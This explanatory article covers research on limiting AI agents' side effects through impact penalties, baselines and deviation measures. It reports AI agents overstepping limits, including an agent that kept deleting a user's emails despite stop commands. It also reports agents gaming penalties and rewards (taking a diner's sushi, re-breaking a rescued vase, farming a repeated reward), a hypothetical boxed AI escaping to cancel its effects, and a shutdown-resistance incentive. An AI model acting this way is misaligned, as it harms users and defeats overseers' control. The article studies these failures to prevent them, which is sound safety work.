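# Limiting what an AI agent changes: impact penalties, restricted actions and boundaries

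## Why limit an agent's effects as well as its goals?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as one that steers a robot or operates someone's email account. Much of the work on making agents safe tries to state the goal correctly or train the agent to pursue what people actually want. Other research leaves the goal as it is and limits what the agent changes while pursuing it. Researchers have proposed penalizing an agent for the changes it makes, confining it to a set of permitted actions, and requiring it to respect the boundaries of people and other systems. They propose these limits because a goal usually describes a small part of the world, while the agent's actions can affect much more of it.

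*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and its goal gives the vase no value. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change that an agent causes and that its task did not require. The robot causes it without malfunctioning.

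### The robot's problem in the terms of reinforcement learning

Researchers mostly state the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from experience to collect as much reward as it can. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook defines the basic terms. The *agent* makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each time step the agent receives the *state*, a description of the current situation (where the robot is, where the box is, whether the vase is whole), and picks an *action*, such as one step forward. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of the agent choosing each action in each state. Work on side effects usually adds a *no-op*, the action of doing nothing for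 one time step.

If the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, the setup is called a *Markov decision process*. To meet this condition, the description of the state has to include everything about the past that still affects the future.

The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the total reward it collects over time. Designers usually *discount* later rewards. They pick a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ to the power k − 1. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts from that state and follows that policy. An *optimal* policy achieves the highest possible value.

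Suppose, for example, that the robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the far side of the room, and that γ is 0.9. The straight path, through the vase, takes four steps, for a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The path around the vase takes six steps, for a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The optimal policy therefore breaks the vase. It would do so even if the detour added only one step, because any delay lowers the return and breaking the vase does not. Turner and Multicore write in *Impact Regularization* that the optimal policy for such a reward "makes a huge mess as it sprints to the other side."

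More training therefore does not help, because a well-trained robot will take the short path every time, while a clumsy one might miss the vase by accident. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) limits its definition of side effects to those that would still occur if the agent had the best possible policy for the reward the designer wrote down.

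According to the textbook, a reward should specify "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." This is good advice, because a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. But what happens to the vase is part of the "how", so a reward that follows the advice can leave it out. One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. For simplicity, the example has only two states, battery high and battery low. If this robot knocked something over while searching for cans, neither its reward nor its state would reflect that.

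### Why nobody can list everything that should stay the same

Subtracting reward for breaking the vase protects only the vase. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety research, adds scratching the furniture and bumping into people. The agent loses no reward for any harm the designer leaves off the list, so it will cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. In practice, designers patch the reward each time they catch the agent doing something objectionable. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues call this tedious and note that it doesn't protect against side effects the designer neither foresaw nor observed.

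Researchers in the field compare this with the *frame problem*, an older puzzle in artificial intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two formulas of logic, one stating that painting an object gives it a new colour and the other that moving an object gives it a new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the formulas imply that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that the move changed its colour. Someone has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. With M actions and N properties, this takes nearly M × N extra statements. A modest system with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000, nearly all too obvious for anyone to think of writing down.

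Logicians have more or less solved their version. They assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary, a default known as the common sense law of inertia. The solution does not carry over to side effects, because it is a rule for predicting. The robot with the box may correctly predict that the vase will break, but its designers lack a default about what *ought* to stay as it is.

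Even the predictive rule depends on a choice of which properties to count. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the point with an invented property, by which every particle in the universe is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Flicking the switch then changes an astronomical number of things. Nobody would call that a large effect, because people don't care whether a particle is a fridgeon. A designer who wants an agent to "change little" also has to decide which properties matter.

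There is still some reason to think a rough general rule could help. Lindner and colleagues split the true reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should behave in its environment whatever the task. Designers tend to get the task part roughly right, since they built the agent for it. The environment part goes wrong more easily because it has to cover everything else. However, people have already arranged most of the places where agents work to suit themselves, so an unplanned change is more likely to make things worse than better. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) even infers what people want from the state of the environment when a robot first encounters it. Side effects are also similar across tasks. Neither a painting robot nor a cleaning robot should knock over the furniture, so a penalty that worked for one might work for the other.

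### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A badly written reward is a far more serious problem if the agent destroys something before its designers can fix the reward and run the agent again. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) makes this the main argument for limiting effects. If the agent avoids changes that would reduce what its designers can later achieve, they can correct a mistaken reward and still get most of what they wanted. On this view, the limit protects against errors in the goal even when the designers don't know beforehand what the errors are. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, argue that side effects matter because people will later want other things done in the same place. If an agent breaks a vase, for example, nobody can put flowers in it afterwards.

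For most of the history of this research, the agents studied moved around small simulated grids. Language models now act through email, file systems and payment services, where their side effects have real consequences. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts these agents with chatbots. When a chatbot gets something wrong, the user can notice the error and discard the answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent with access to tools turns the same error into a deletion or a payment. An early irreversible step also limits which corrections are possible later.

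*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) recounts how an alignment director at Meta watched a software agent, OpenClaw, start deleting the contents of her inbox. From her phone, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Deletions made up 39% of the operations involved, and 42% of the reports described harm outside the project the agent was working on. Because the study collected only reports of problems, its figures don't measure how often agents cause them. In these reports, though, the harm often affected things outside the task. A backup can restore a deleted file, but some harm, such as leaking a password, can't be undone.

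Developers' own guidance also addresses this concern. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains that description, says an agent is expected to fill in missing details on its own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects." The October 2026 revision, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists harm minimization among five underlying values. Written guidance relies on the model to judge what counts as a side effect, which research on limiting effects tries to define more exactly.

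### Needless changes and necessary ones

A simple ban on irreversible actions would prevent an agent from doing some tasks that people want done. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a vase and an omelette. A robot can cross a room without breaking the vase if it takes a little longer, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and a broken egg is as permanent as a broken vase. A strict rule that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state would therefore rule out the omelette, however much someone wanted it.

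Giving the agent a flat bonus for keeping its actions reversible is not enough either. Once the agent breaks the first egg, it loses the bonus. After that, the bonus gives it no reason to avoid greater damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire. Designers want the agent to avoid needless changes, make the necessary ones, and keep those as small as the task allows.

### Three kinds of limit

An *impact penalty* leaves every action open to the agent but reduces its reward when it changes things. The robot may still walk through the vase, but it will go around unless the detour would reduce its reward by more than the penalty. The designer does not have to name the vase, and instead hopes that a general measure of change will cover it, along with the socket and the walls.

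*Restricting actions* removes options altogether. The designer, or a separate program between the agent and the world, blocks the step that would take the robot into the vase. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) grant that such constraints work well where people know exactly what the agent must avoid. People sometimes do know this for software agents. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) aims to bound the probability that an agent triggers any irreversible action, such as deleting a database or wiring a payment, before its task ends. Its method of filtering actions does not depend on which language model chooses them, because the model is opaque and its owner will probably replace it within months.

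*Respecting boundaries* focuses on whom an agent's changes affect rather than how much it changes. A boundary is whatever separates the inside of a living or social system from its surroundings, such as a person's skin, the walls of a house, or the password on an account. An agent under this requirement could change much of the world, provided it did not force its way into what belongs to others. Amodei and colleagues gave a reason for this approach when they called side effects a proxy for negative externalities, meaning harm to parties whose interests the agent's task leaves out. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to prevent it. Whether mathematics can define such a boundary precisely enough for a machine to use is a difficult question.

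### The general form of an impact penalty

Charging for impact has the most settled mathematical form. Lindner and colleagues give a formula that covers most of the proposals in the literature. In slightly simplified notation it is:

R(s) = r(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, r(s) is the reward the designer specified, and R(s) is the reward the agent actually receives. The penalty has three parts:

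- The *baseline*, b, is the state with which one compares the agent's effects, for instance the room as it would have been if the robot had stood still.
- The *deviation measure*, d, is the formula that turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number.
- The *penalty weight*, λ, is zero or more and sets how heavily that number counts against the task.

Some papers write the weight as β. Designers can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, so they can trace a fault in the agent's behaviour to one or the other. The form is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on one such penalty but adjusts λ while the agent is running.

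Suppose the earlier robot, with γ at 0.9, is penalized once, on the second step, when it breaks the vase. If the broken vase counts as a deviation of 1 and λ is 0.2, the discounted penalty is 0.18. This lowers the value of the straight path from about 0.73 to 0.55, below the 0.59 for going around, so the robot goes around. Now suppose a cooking robot, with the same γ and λ, gets a reward of 1 for an omelette after four steps and breaks the eggs on the second step, which also counts as a deviation of 1. Making the omelette is also worth about 0.55, but the only alternative is to make no omelette and get no reward, so the robot breaks the eggs. The penalty is the same in both cases, but the robots act differently because only the first has another way to finish its task.

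## Compared with what is an effect measured?

The choice of baseline for an impact penalty hardly matters when a robot crosses an otherwise still room, because the room would have stayed as the robot found it if the robot had stood still. But in most places, people and natural processes also change things, so the baseline determines which changes count as the agent's own.

Researchers have mainly used four baselines: the starting state, the world if the agent had never been switched on, the world if it had done nothing throughout, and the world if it had skipped only its latest action. Each can give the agent a reason to do something its designers would not want.

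### The state in which the agent started

The *starting state* baseline compares the present with the moment the agent began work. It penalizes the agent for every change since then, whatever the cause. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that even the moving hands of a clock would count. An agent can therefore lower its penalty by *interference*, which means stopping a change it did not cause.

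Krakovna and colleagues (2018) built a simulated restaurant to test for this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry diner eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there by a route that leaves the sushi alone or by one that pushes it off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, so the task itself gives the agent no reason to push the sushi off.

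The researchers trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes, or complete runs of the task, with each combination of a baseline and a deviation measure. For each combination they tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that worked best. They then scored the agent's behaviour from 0 (undesired) to 1 (desired), using a measure that the agent never saw.

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. It did so both under a penalty based on relative reachability, which measures how much harder other states have become to reach, and under a penalty for changes in attainable utility, the most reward it could still collect for other goals. With either of the two baselines based on doing nothing, it scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so penalties measured from the starting state led to worse behaviour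 than no penalty.

A cruder measure, based only on how hard it was to return to the starting state, did not lead the agent to take the sushi. This was because the agent could never return to that state, so its penalty was always at the maximum and had no influence on its choices. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna called this an artifact of the small environment.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a formal test for interference. They set the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the reward or penalty meant to prevent side effects. If any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere. In the restaurant example, an agent without a task should have no reason to take people's food. The researchers also used this example to test agents that earned extra reward for keeping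 possible future tasks achievable. These agents interfered once per episode on average without a baseline, and never when the baseline was doing nothing.

### A world without the agent's actions

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) proposed comparing the world with one in which nobody had successfully switched the AI on. To make that alternative a real possibility, they suggested sending the "on" signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. The AI would then compare how likely various futures are if the signal arrives with how likely they are if it does not.

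The comparison is complicated because people who saw the AI fail to start would probably try again, and people may behave differently if they know an AI is running. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is active. The box is meant to ensure that only the AI's decisions, not its mere existence, can make a visible difference.

Later researchers mostly use a version that is easier to simulate, the *inaction* baseline, in which the agent is present but takes the no-op at every step from the beginning. This differs slightly from having no agent because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent's presence can affect the environment. For example, a robot standing still in a doorway blocks it.

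Both versions remove the agent's reason to take the sushi, since the diner also eats it in the world where the agent does nothing. But comparing the present with a world without the agent's actions can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the result of its own action to lower its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) showed this with a second conveyor belt, which carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation from the baseline.

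Suppose the agent rescues the vase with 15 steps left, and the penalty subtracts 2 for every step the vase is whole. Ignoring discounting, if the agent then stands still, it loses 30 and ends with 20. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks after three steps, it loses only 6 and ends with 44. It has already collected the reward for the rescue, so it gains 24 by letting the vase break.

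The agent in the experiment did this. It used relative reachability with discounting, which makes a state count for less the longer it takes to reach. It scored 0 even with the best of the eight penalty weights, while an agent without a penalty scored 0.98. A lower weight could not help much, because the agent lost no reward by moving and had no further reward to lose, so any penalty made putting the vase back worthwhile.

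Some versions of the penalty avoided the problem by counting only whether the agent could still reach a state, however long that took, and ignoring any increase in its options. Rescuing the vase then left no penalty to offset, because the agent could always put it back and so had lost no options. However, these versions don't penalize reversible changes.

### Skipping only the latest action

Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent offsetting. At each step, it compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had replaced only its latest action with the no-op.

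When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, it is penalized for the difference between lifting it and leaving it there. From the next step on, the vase will stay safe if the agent does nothing, so standing still adds no penalty. If the single penalty is 2, the agent ends with 48. Putting the vase back would add another penalty and earn no further reward, so the agent no longer has a reason to do it.

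In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues (2018), this baseline avoided both faults. The results for relative reachability with discounting were as follows:

| Baseline | What happened to the sushi | What happened to the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent took it from the diner | The agent rescued it and left it safe |
| Inaction from the start | The diner ate it | The agent rescued it, then put it back to break |
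| Stepwise inaction | The diner ate it | The agent rescued it and left it safe |

These are small grids, each designed to expose one fault, and the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. An agent outside a simulation would have to estimate this.

Turner and colleagues treat the choice of baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting state is a good baseline if people have already arranged things as they want them. Inaction from the start is a good baseline if processes already under way will produce what people want. Stepwise inaction allows for people who keep adjusting to what the agent does. If a robot moves a shelf and the staff reorganize their work around it, moving the shelf back a month later could do more harm than leaving it. Naiff and Goel (*Low-impact agency*, 2023) give this as a reason to worry more about offsetting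 old changes than recent ones.

The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) chooses it over the starting state and inaction from the start, for the same reasons as Turner and colleagues.

### Effects that arrive late

In its simplest form, stepwise inaction misses any effect that takes more than one step to appear. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, just as it would be if the agent had held on to it. By the time it hits the ground, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

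Researchers fix this with *rollouts*, which are simulated futures. The agent simulates what would happen if it did nothing from now on, first from the actual state and then from the baseline state. The vase falls and breaks in the first simulation but stays whole in the second, where the agent never let go of it. The agent receives a penalty for this difference as soon as it drops the vase.

Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later step, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) instead combine all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones. They first choose something to value, V, such as how easily the agent can reach a certain state. The value of a whole rollout is then:

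RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γ · V(s₁) + γ² · V(s₂) + …]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the states one and two steps later if the agent does nothing, and γ is the discount. For example, let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and let γ be 0.9. If the agent holds on to the vase, RV is 1. If it drops the vase, which breaks two steps later, only the first two terms are nonzero, and RV is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9), or 0.19. The difference of 0.81 enters the penalty as soon as the agent drops the vase. Comparing only the present states would give 0.

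The simulated futures also have a weakness, because they assume that the agent takes one action and then stops acting. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the simulation, it is in the air and has no way to prepare for the landing, so the penalty may include a fall that would never happen. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next.

*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) makes this more flexible kind of comparison. It changes only the first action and then follows the same fixed policy, which can be something other than doing nothing. Subtracting a reference future from the result gives a positive number for each event the action makes more likely and a negative number for each one it makes less likely.

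### When people want the agent to undo something

Rollouts don't solve every problem with late effects. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door behind it.

With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulated future shows the vase falling. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing it would not remove the first penalty, and may even add another for changing the default. If the baseline instead assumes inaction from the start, the comparison is with a closed door and a whole vase, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

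Krakovna's July 2020 post on baselines gives a more serious example. An agent driving a car accelerates towards its destination, and the car will then keep moving at a constant speed if the agent does nothing. Further along the road, the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, running over the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to brake.

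Closing the door and braking are both offsetting, since the agent is undoing the effect of something it did earlier. Putting the vase back on the belt is also offsetting, but it undoes the effect the task was meant to achieve, which was saving the vase. The open door is only a side effect of going to the store. Stepwise inaction removes the incentive for both wanted and unwanted offsetting.

For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues changed their recommendation in 2020 to inaction from the start, and relied on the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. The designer would reward the agent for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of once for the rescue. If the agent received a reward of 4 and a penalty of 2 on each of those steps, it would gain 2 a step by keeping the vase safe, and would lose that gain by putting the vase back.

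Krakovna told AXRP that the original reward had been badly designed. In the first version of the environment, the agent kept putting the vase back and rescuing it to collect the reward again. The researchers stopped this by making it impossible to rescue the vase twice.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections to relying on the reward to stop an agent from undoing its task. A reward large enough to do this may also make the agent ignore other harm that comes with the finished task. Many tasks have no clear finished state to reward. An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

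Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the further difficulty that if an AI finds a cure for cancer, people will live longer and do many things they otherwise would not have done. These are all deviations from a world in which the AI did nothing, and no designer could write a reward for each of them. Krakovna agreed and had no good answer.

As one compromise, Krakovna's 2020 post proposes restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the agent is rewarded for rescuing the vase, the baseline would start from the state in which the vase is safe. The shopping agent would still have a reason to close the door, because it has not yet received a reward. The method requires rewards that are rare and given only for real results, as well as rollouts at each restart and at the end. In 2021 Krakovna described a similar idea as "a bit hacky."

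Lindner and colleagues would use a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to find the consequences of reaching the goal. The agent would not be allowed to undo those consequences but could undo anything else. This requires a task with a definite goal and an existing causal graph. Naiff and Goel discuss having the agent choose its actions for a fixed number of steps at once and comparing the result with doing nothing over that period. The agent could then close a door it had recently opened but would have no incentive to reverse old changes. It would also not be penalized for effects that appeared after the period ended.

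### When doing nothing causes a crash

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a reasonable point of comparison, which is false when the agent is driving a moving car. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2018), an agent drives along a winding road, where a no-op at any moment leads to a crash. The crash becomes the stepwise baseline, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Inaction from the start can have the same problem because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

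Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) disagree, arguing that a baseline shows what happens by default, and that a bad default is not a side effect because the agent did not cause it. This argument is convincing for events unrelated to the agent, such as a diner eating sushi, but less convincing for a driver, who is responsible for the car.

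Designers could replace the no-op with a sensible routine, such as following the road, but they would need different routines for different tasks, since one that suits a car is useless for a cleaning robot. A general penalty was appealing because it would spare them that work. Experts can sometimes write a safe policy by hand, though this takes time. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen, and using it in place of inaction.

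Another option is to compare the agent with a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. The baseline is how well things would be expected to go if the agent handed over every decision. Kosoy's baseline judges performance rather than measuring change, but an impact penalty based on the same idea would compare the agent's driving with a human's driving instead of with a car that nobody is steering.

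For software agents, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes setting the baseline in a contract. The contract lists the outside things that matter, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to other people and security permissions, and names a safe default action that uses as little authority as possible. An action has a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the likely next state of something on the list and the agent cannot quickly and freely reverse the change on its own. The agent's internal reasoning does not count as a side effect.

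The operator who pays the charge for risky actions cannot change the default after seeing the charge. Otherwise, an operator whose agent was about to delete some records could avoid the charge by naming deletion as the default. People still have to choose a suitable default in advance for each kind of work.

### Small actions with large consequences

Even a well-chosen baseline can make a harmless action look drastic. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of that, and Alice wins. The result is very different from what it would have been without the AI, but it would be odd to call making breakfast a high-impact action, since many minor events could have swung the election.

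Lindner and colleagues explain that in a chaotic environment, where tiny differences grow quickly, every ordinary action leads to a future very unlike the baseline. The agent then does nothing, because any other choice incurs too large a penalty. If the designers lower the penalty weight until the agent starts to act, it may also cause serious harm, because the penalty does not distinguish between harm and a harmless change in the weather. Making the agent better at predicting consequences makes this worse, since it then foresees more of the differences that it is penalized for.

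Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities instead of particular futures. Before breakfast, the AI cannot tell which candidate the apricots will help, so Alice's chance of winning is about the same whatever the AI serves. If the AI planned to rig the count, her chance would change a great deal, and so would the penalty. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that put this into practice.

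However, comparing the probabilities of outcomes can miss interference. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) consider a person who enters a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere on those occasions, and should not break the vase on the others. But if it kept the person out and broke the vase itself one time in ten, the vase would be just as likely to break.

To rule this out, the researchers suggest a baseline in which the same chance events happen as in the agent's own world. A simulator can do this by reusing its random seed, the number from which it generates chance events. Krakovna told AXRP that this solution was unsatisfying because it is unclear how it would work outside a simulation.

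## Can impact be measured by how much the world changes?

After choosing a baseline, designers need a deviation measure to quantify the difference from it. The obvious measure, how much of the world is different, is hard to use because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, every action changes the whole physical future. If an AI runs, particles end up in different places than if it had stayed off, and the differences grow with time. In an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong writes that if a plant in a back garden had been a different species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes.

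Adding up how far every particle has moved would be a poor measure of an AI's impact because random events all over the universe would dominate the total, as Turner notes in *Worrying about the Vase*. Armstrong and Levinstein want a measure that leaves out trivial differences, such as the atoms of the US president being slightly further to the left, but counts important ones, such as the AI eliminating humanity.

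They propose four measures, all of which use as their baseline a world where the AI was never switched on. Below, X means that the AI is on and ¬X that it is off. P(A | X) is the probability of A if the AI is on.

### Grouping similar worlds

Comparing the probabilities of complete worlds does not help. Every complete description of a world either includes a running AI or doesn't, so any world that is possible if the AI runs has probability zero if it doesn't, and vice versa. This is true even if all the AI ever does is make one paperclip.

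The first proposal, *coarse-graining*, groups worlds that look alike in chosen respects. The designers pick a very large number of varied variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values for all of them count as the same. If V is one combination of values, the measure is:

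impact = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Suppose that, with the AI off, three yes-or-no variables each have an independent 50% chance of "yes": whether it rains in Dhaka tomorrow, whether the Shanghai exchange closes higher, and whether a certain county uses more electricity than today. Each of the eight possible combinations then has a probability of 0.125.

Under one plan, the AI filters spam and uses a little power, which raises the chance of higher electricity use in the county to 51%. The four combinations with higher use then have a probability of 0.1275 each and the other four 0.1225, so the impact is 0.0025. Under another plan, the AI takes over the county's factories to build computers, and electricity use is certain to rise. Four combinations go up to 0.25 and four drop to 0, so the impact is 0.125. If the designers set the limit on impact at 0.01, the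 AI may filter spam but not take over the factories.

This formula works less well with more variables. With 30 variables, there are over a billion combinations, each with a probability below one in a billion. The takeover then changes each combination's probability by less than one in a billion, so it passes easily. The maximum would still catch an AI that forced the world into one particular combination, but not one that fixed a single variable and left the rest to chance. Armstrong's 2012 post adds up the differences instead, which gives 0.02 for the spam filter and 1 for the takeover, however many unaffected variables there are. Armstrong and Levinstein also allow for "softer" versions of the maximum.

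They think millions or billions of variables would be needed to constrain a very capable AI. The AI only estimates how its actions would affect these variables, so nobody has to measure them. The variables must not depend too directly on whether the AI is on. For example, the AI's own electricity use would be a bad choice, but a whole county's would work if the AI's share were too small to stand out. They hope that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of the variables, so the penalty would deter it early. Deterring it early matters because an AI that already controlled the world could set all the variables to whatever values it liked.

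### Hurricanes and sneezes

In the comments on the 2012 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the penalty would make an AI use enormous power to cancel the accidental effects of its existence. In his example, somebody asks a boxed AI a mathematical question and sneezes on seeing the answer. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realizes this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

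Paul Christiano replied that, as with the voter's breakfast, the penalty depends on what the AI believes when it chooses. Suppose a hurricane happens whenever an odd number of a million independent events occur, and the sneeze is one of those events. If even one of the others is as unpredictable as a coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is 50% with or without the sneeze, so the AI has nothing to cancel. This works only if the AI estimates the probability of each outcome with itself on and with itself off, then subtracts one from the other. If it instead estimated how much the two worlds would differ, it would expect a hurricane to strike somewhere else and count that as a large impact, even without knowing where.

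Christiano's reply dealt with effects that nobody can predict. Another commenter, wedrifid, described an effect that the AI could predict. In this example, the AI's answer completes a proof that leads to a new energy technology. The AI foresees the upheaval, and refusing to answer might be just as revealing. Christiano's version of the proposal avoided this problem by counting only effects outside the box during the next hour. The operators would destroy everything in the box except the answer, and read the answer after the hour ended. Yudkowsky replied that the safety then came from the time limit and the short answer, not from any measure of impact. Christiano described his version as a formal way of telling the AI to stay in its box, and doubted that a more general measure was possible.

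### How much it matters that the AI is on

A second measure is how much learning that an AI is on should change one's expectations of the future. A dangerous AI would be the most important fact about the future. For example, if it were about to cover the planet in paperclip factories, it would hardly matter who won the next election. Learning that a low-impact AI is on should change one's expectations very little.

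To make this precise, Armstrong and Levinstein take a large set of *utility functions*, each of which gives every possible future a score. They also take a large set of facts about the world. The measure is:

impact = the largest value, over all u and F, of |E(u | F, X) − E(u | F, ¬X)|

Here u is one of the utility functions, F is any selection of the facts, and E is the expected score. The formula includes facts because an AI may make little difference on average but a large one in particular circumstances. For instance, Armstrong's 2012 post imagines that certain combinations of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. Without an AI, this fact would matter less than the name of the next president, but an AI trying to seize power could exploit it.

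The designers would have to exclude any utility function that cares directly about whether the AI is on. They would also have to put the functions' scores on a common scale, because multiplying one function by 1,000 would multiply its contribution by 1,000 without changing which futures it favours. The set should contain approximations of everything people care about, because the measure relies on this range of views to separate important differences from unimportant ones. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself might choose the functions.

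### Whether anyone could tell afterwards

If no record remains of someone who lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had very little impact. The third measure applies this test to the AI. It imagines an ideal observer, with almost unlimited time and computing power, who examines the world about 50 years from now and tries to work out whether the AI ever ran. *Reduced impact AI* (2013), the post in which Armstrong first set out the idea, uses a likelihood ratio:

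P(S | X) / P(S | ¬X)

S is everything the observer can see. A ratio of 1 means the data are no evidence either way. An observer who started with even odds and found a ratio of 10 would be about 91% sure the AI had run. The AI can't consult such an observer, so it has to estimate what the observer would conclude.

An ideal observer with access to all the data might detect even the most careful AI, so Armstrong and Levinstein also ask how much of the data the observer would need. They give the observer a random fraction ρ of the data and increase it until the expected ratio, in one direction or the other, exceeds 10. A tiny sample would be enough to detect an AI that had rebuilt the planet, because it would leave traces everywhere, while an AI that had filtered some spam might escape notice until the observer had nearly all the data. A high ρ therefore means a low impact, so the penalty would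 have to be something like 1 − ρ. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula uses ρ itself, which, taken literally, would penalize the lower-impact AI more.

A commenter on the 2013 post suggested that an AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to recreate the art, buildings and people of those 49 years, give the people false memories, and catch up with the light that had already left Earth. The designers could make this harder by giving the observer more precise data about places far from Earth.

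If an agent's effects can't be detected, that is good evidence of low impact, but detectability is a poor measure of harm. Initials carved in granite would be easy to find after 50 years, though they do little harm. A successful cancer treatment would also leave plenty of evidence, so Armstrong and Levinstein add exemptions for the results people want.

### Comparing the overall shape of the future

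The fourth measure compares probability distributions over future worlds instead of trying to match worlds. Without a powerful AI, the probability is spread over many different worlds. If a powerful AI pursued its goal without limits, most of the probability would be concentrated on worlds that suit the goal. Designers could compare the two distributions by their averages, their spread, or the number and height of their peaks.

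The standard way to compare two distributions is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For distributions P and Q, it is:

D(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) · log(P(w) / Q(w))

If some world is possible under P but has probability zero under Q, the fraction's denominator is zero and the total is infinite. Here this happens for every world, because a world without a running AI is impossible once the AI is on. The divergence is infinite whether the AI makes one paperclip or destroys the planet, so it doesn't measure how large the AI's impact is.

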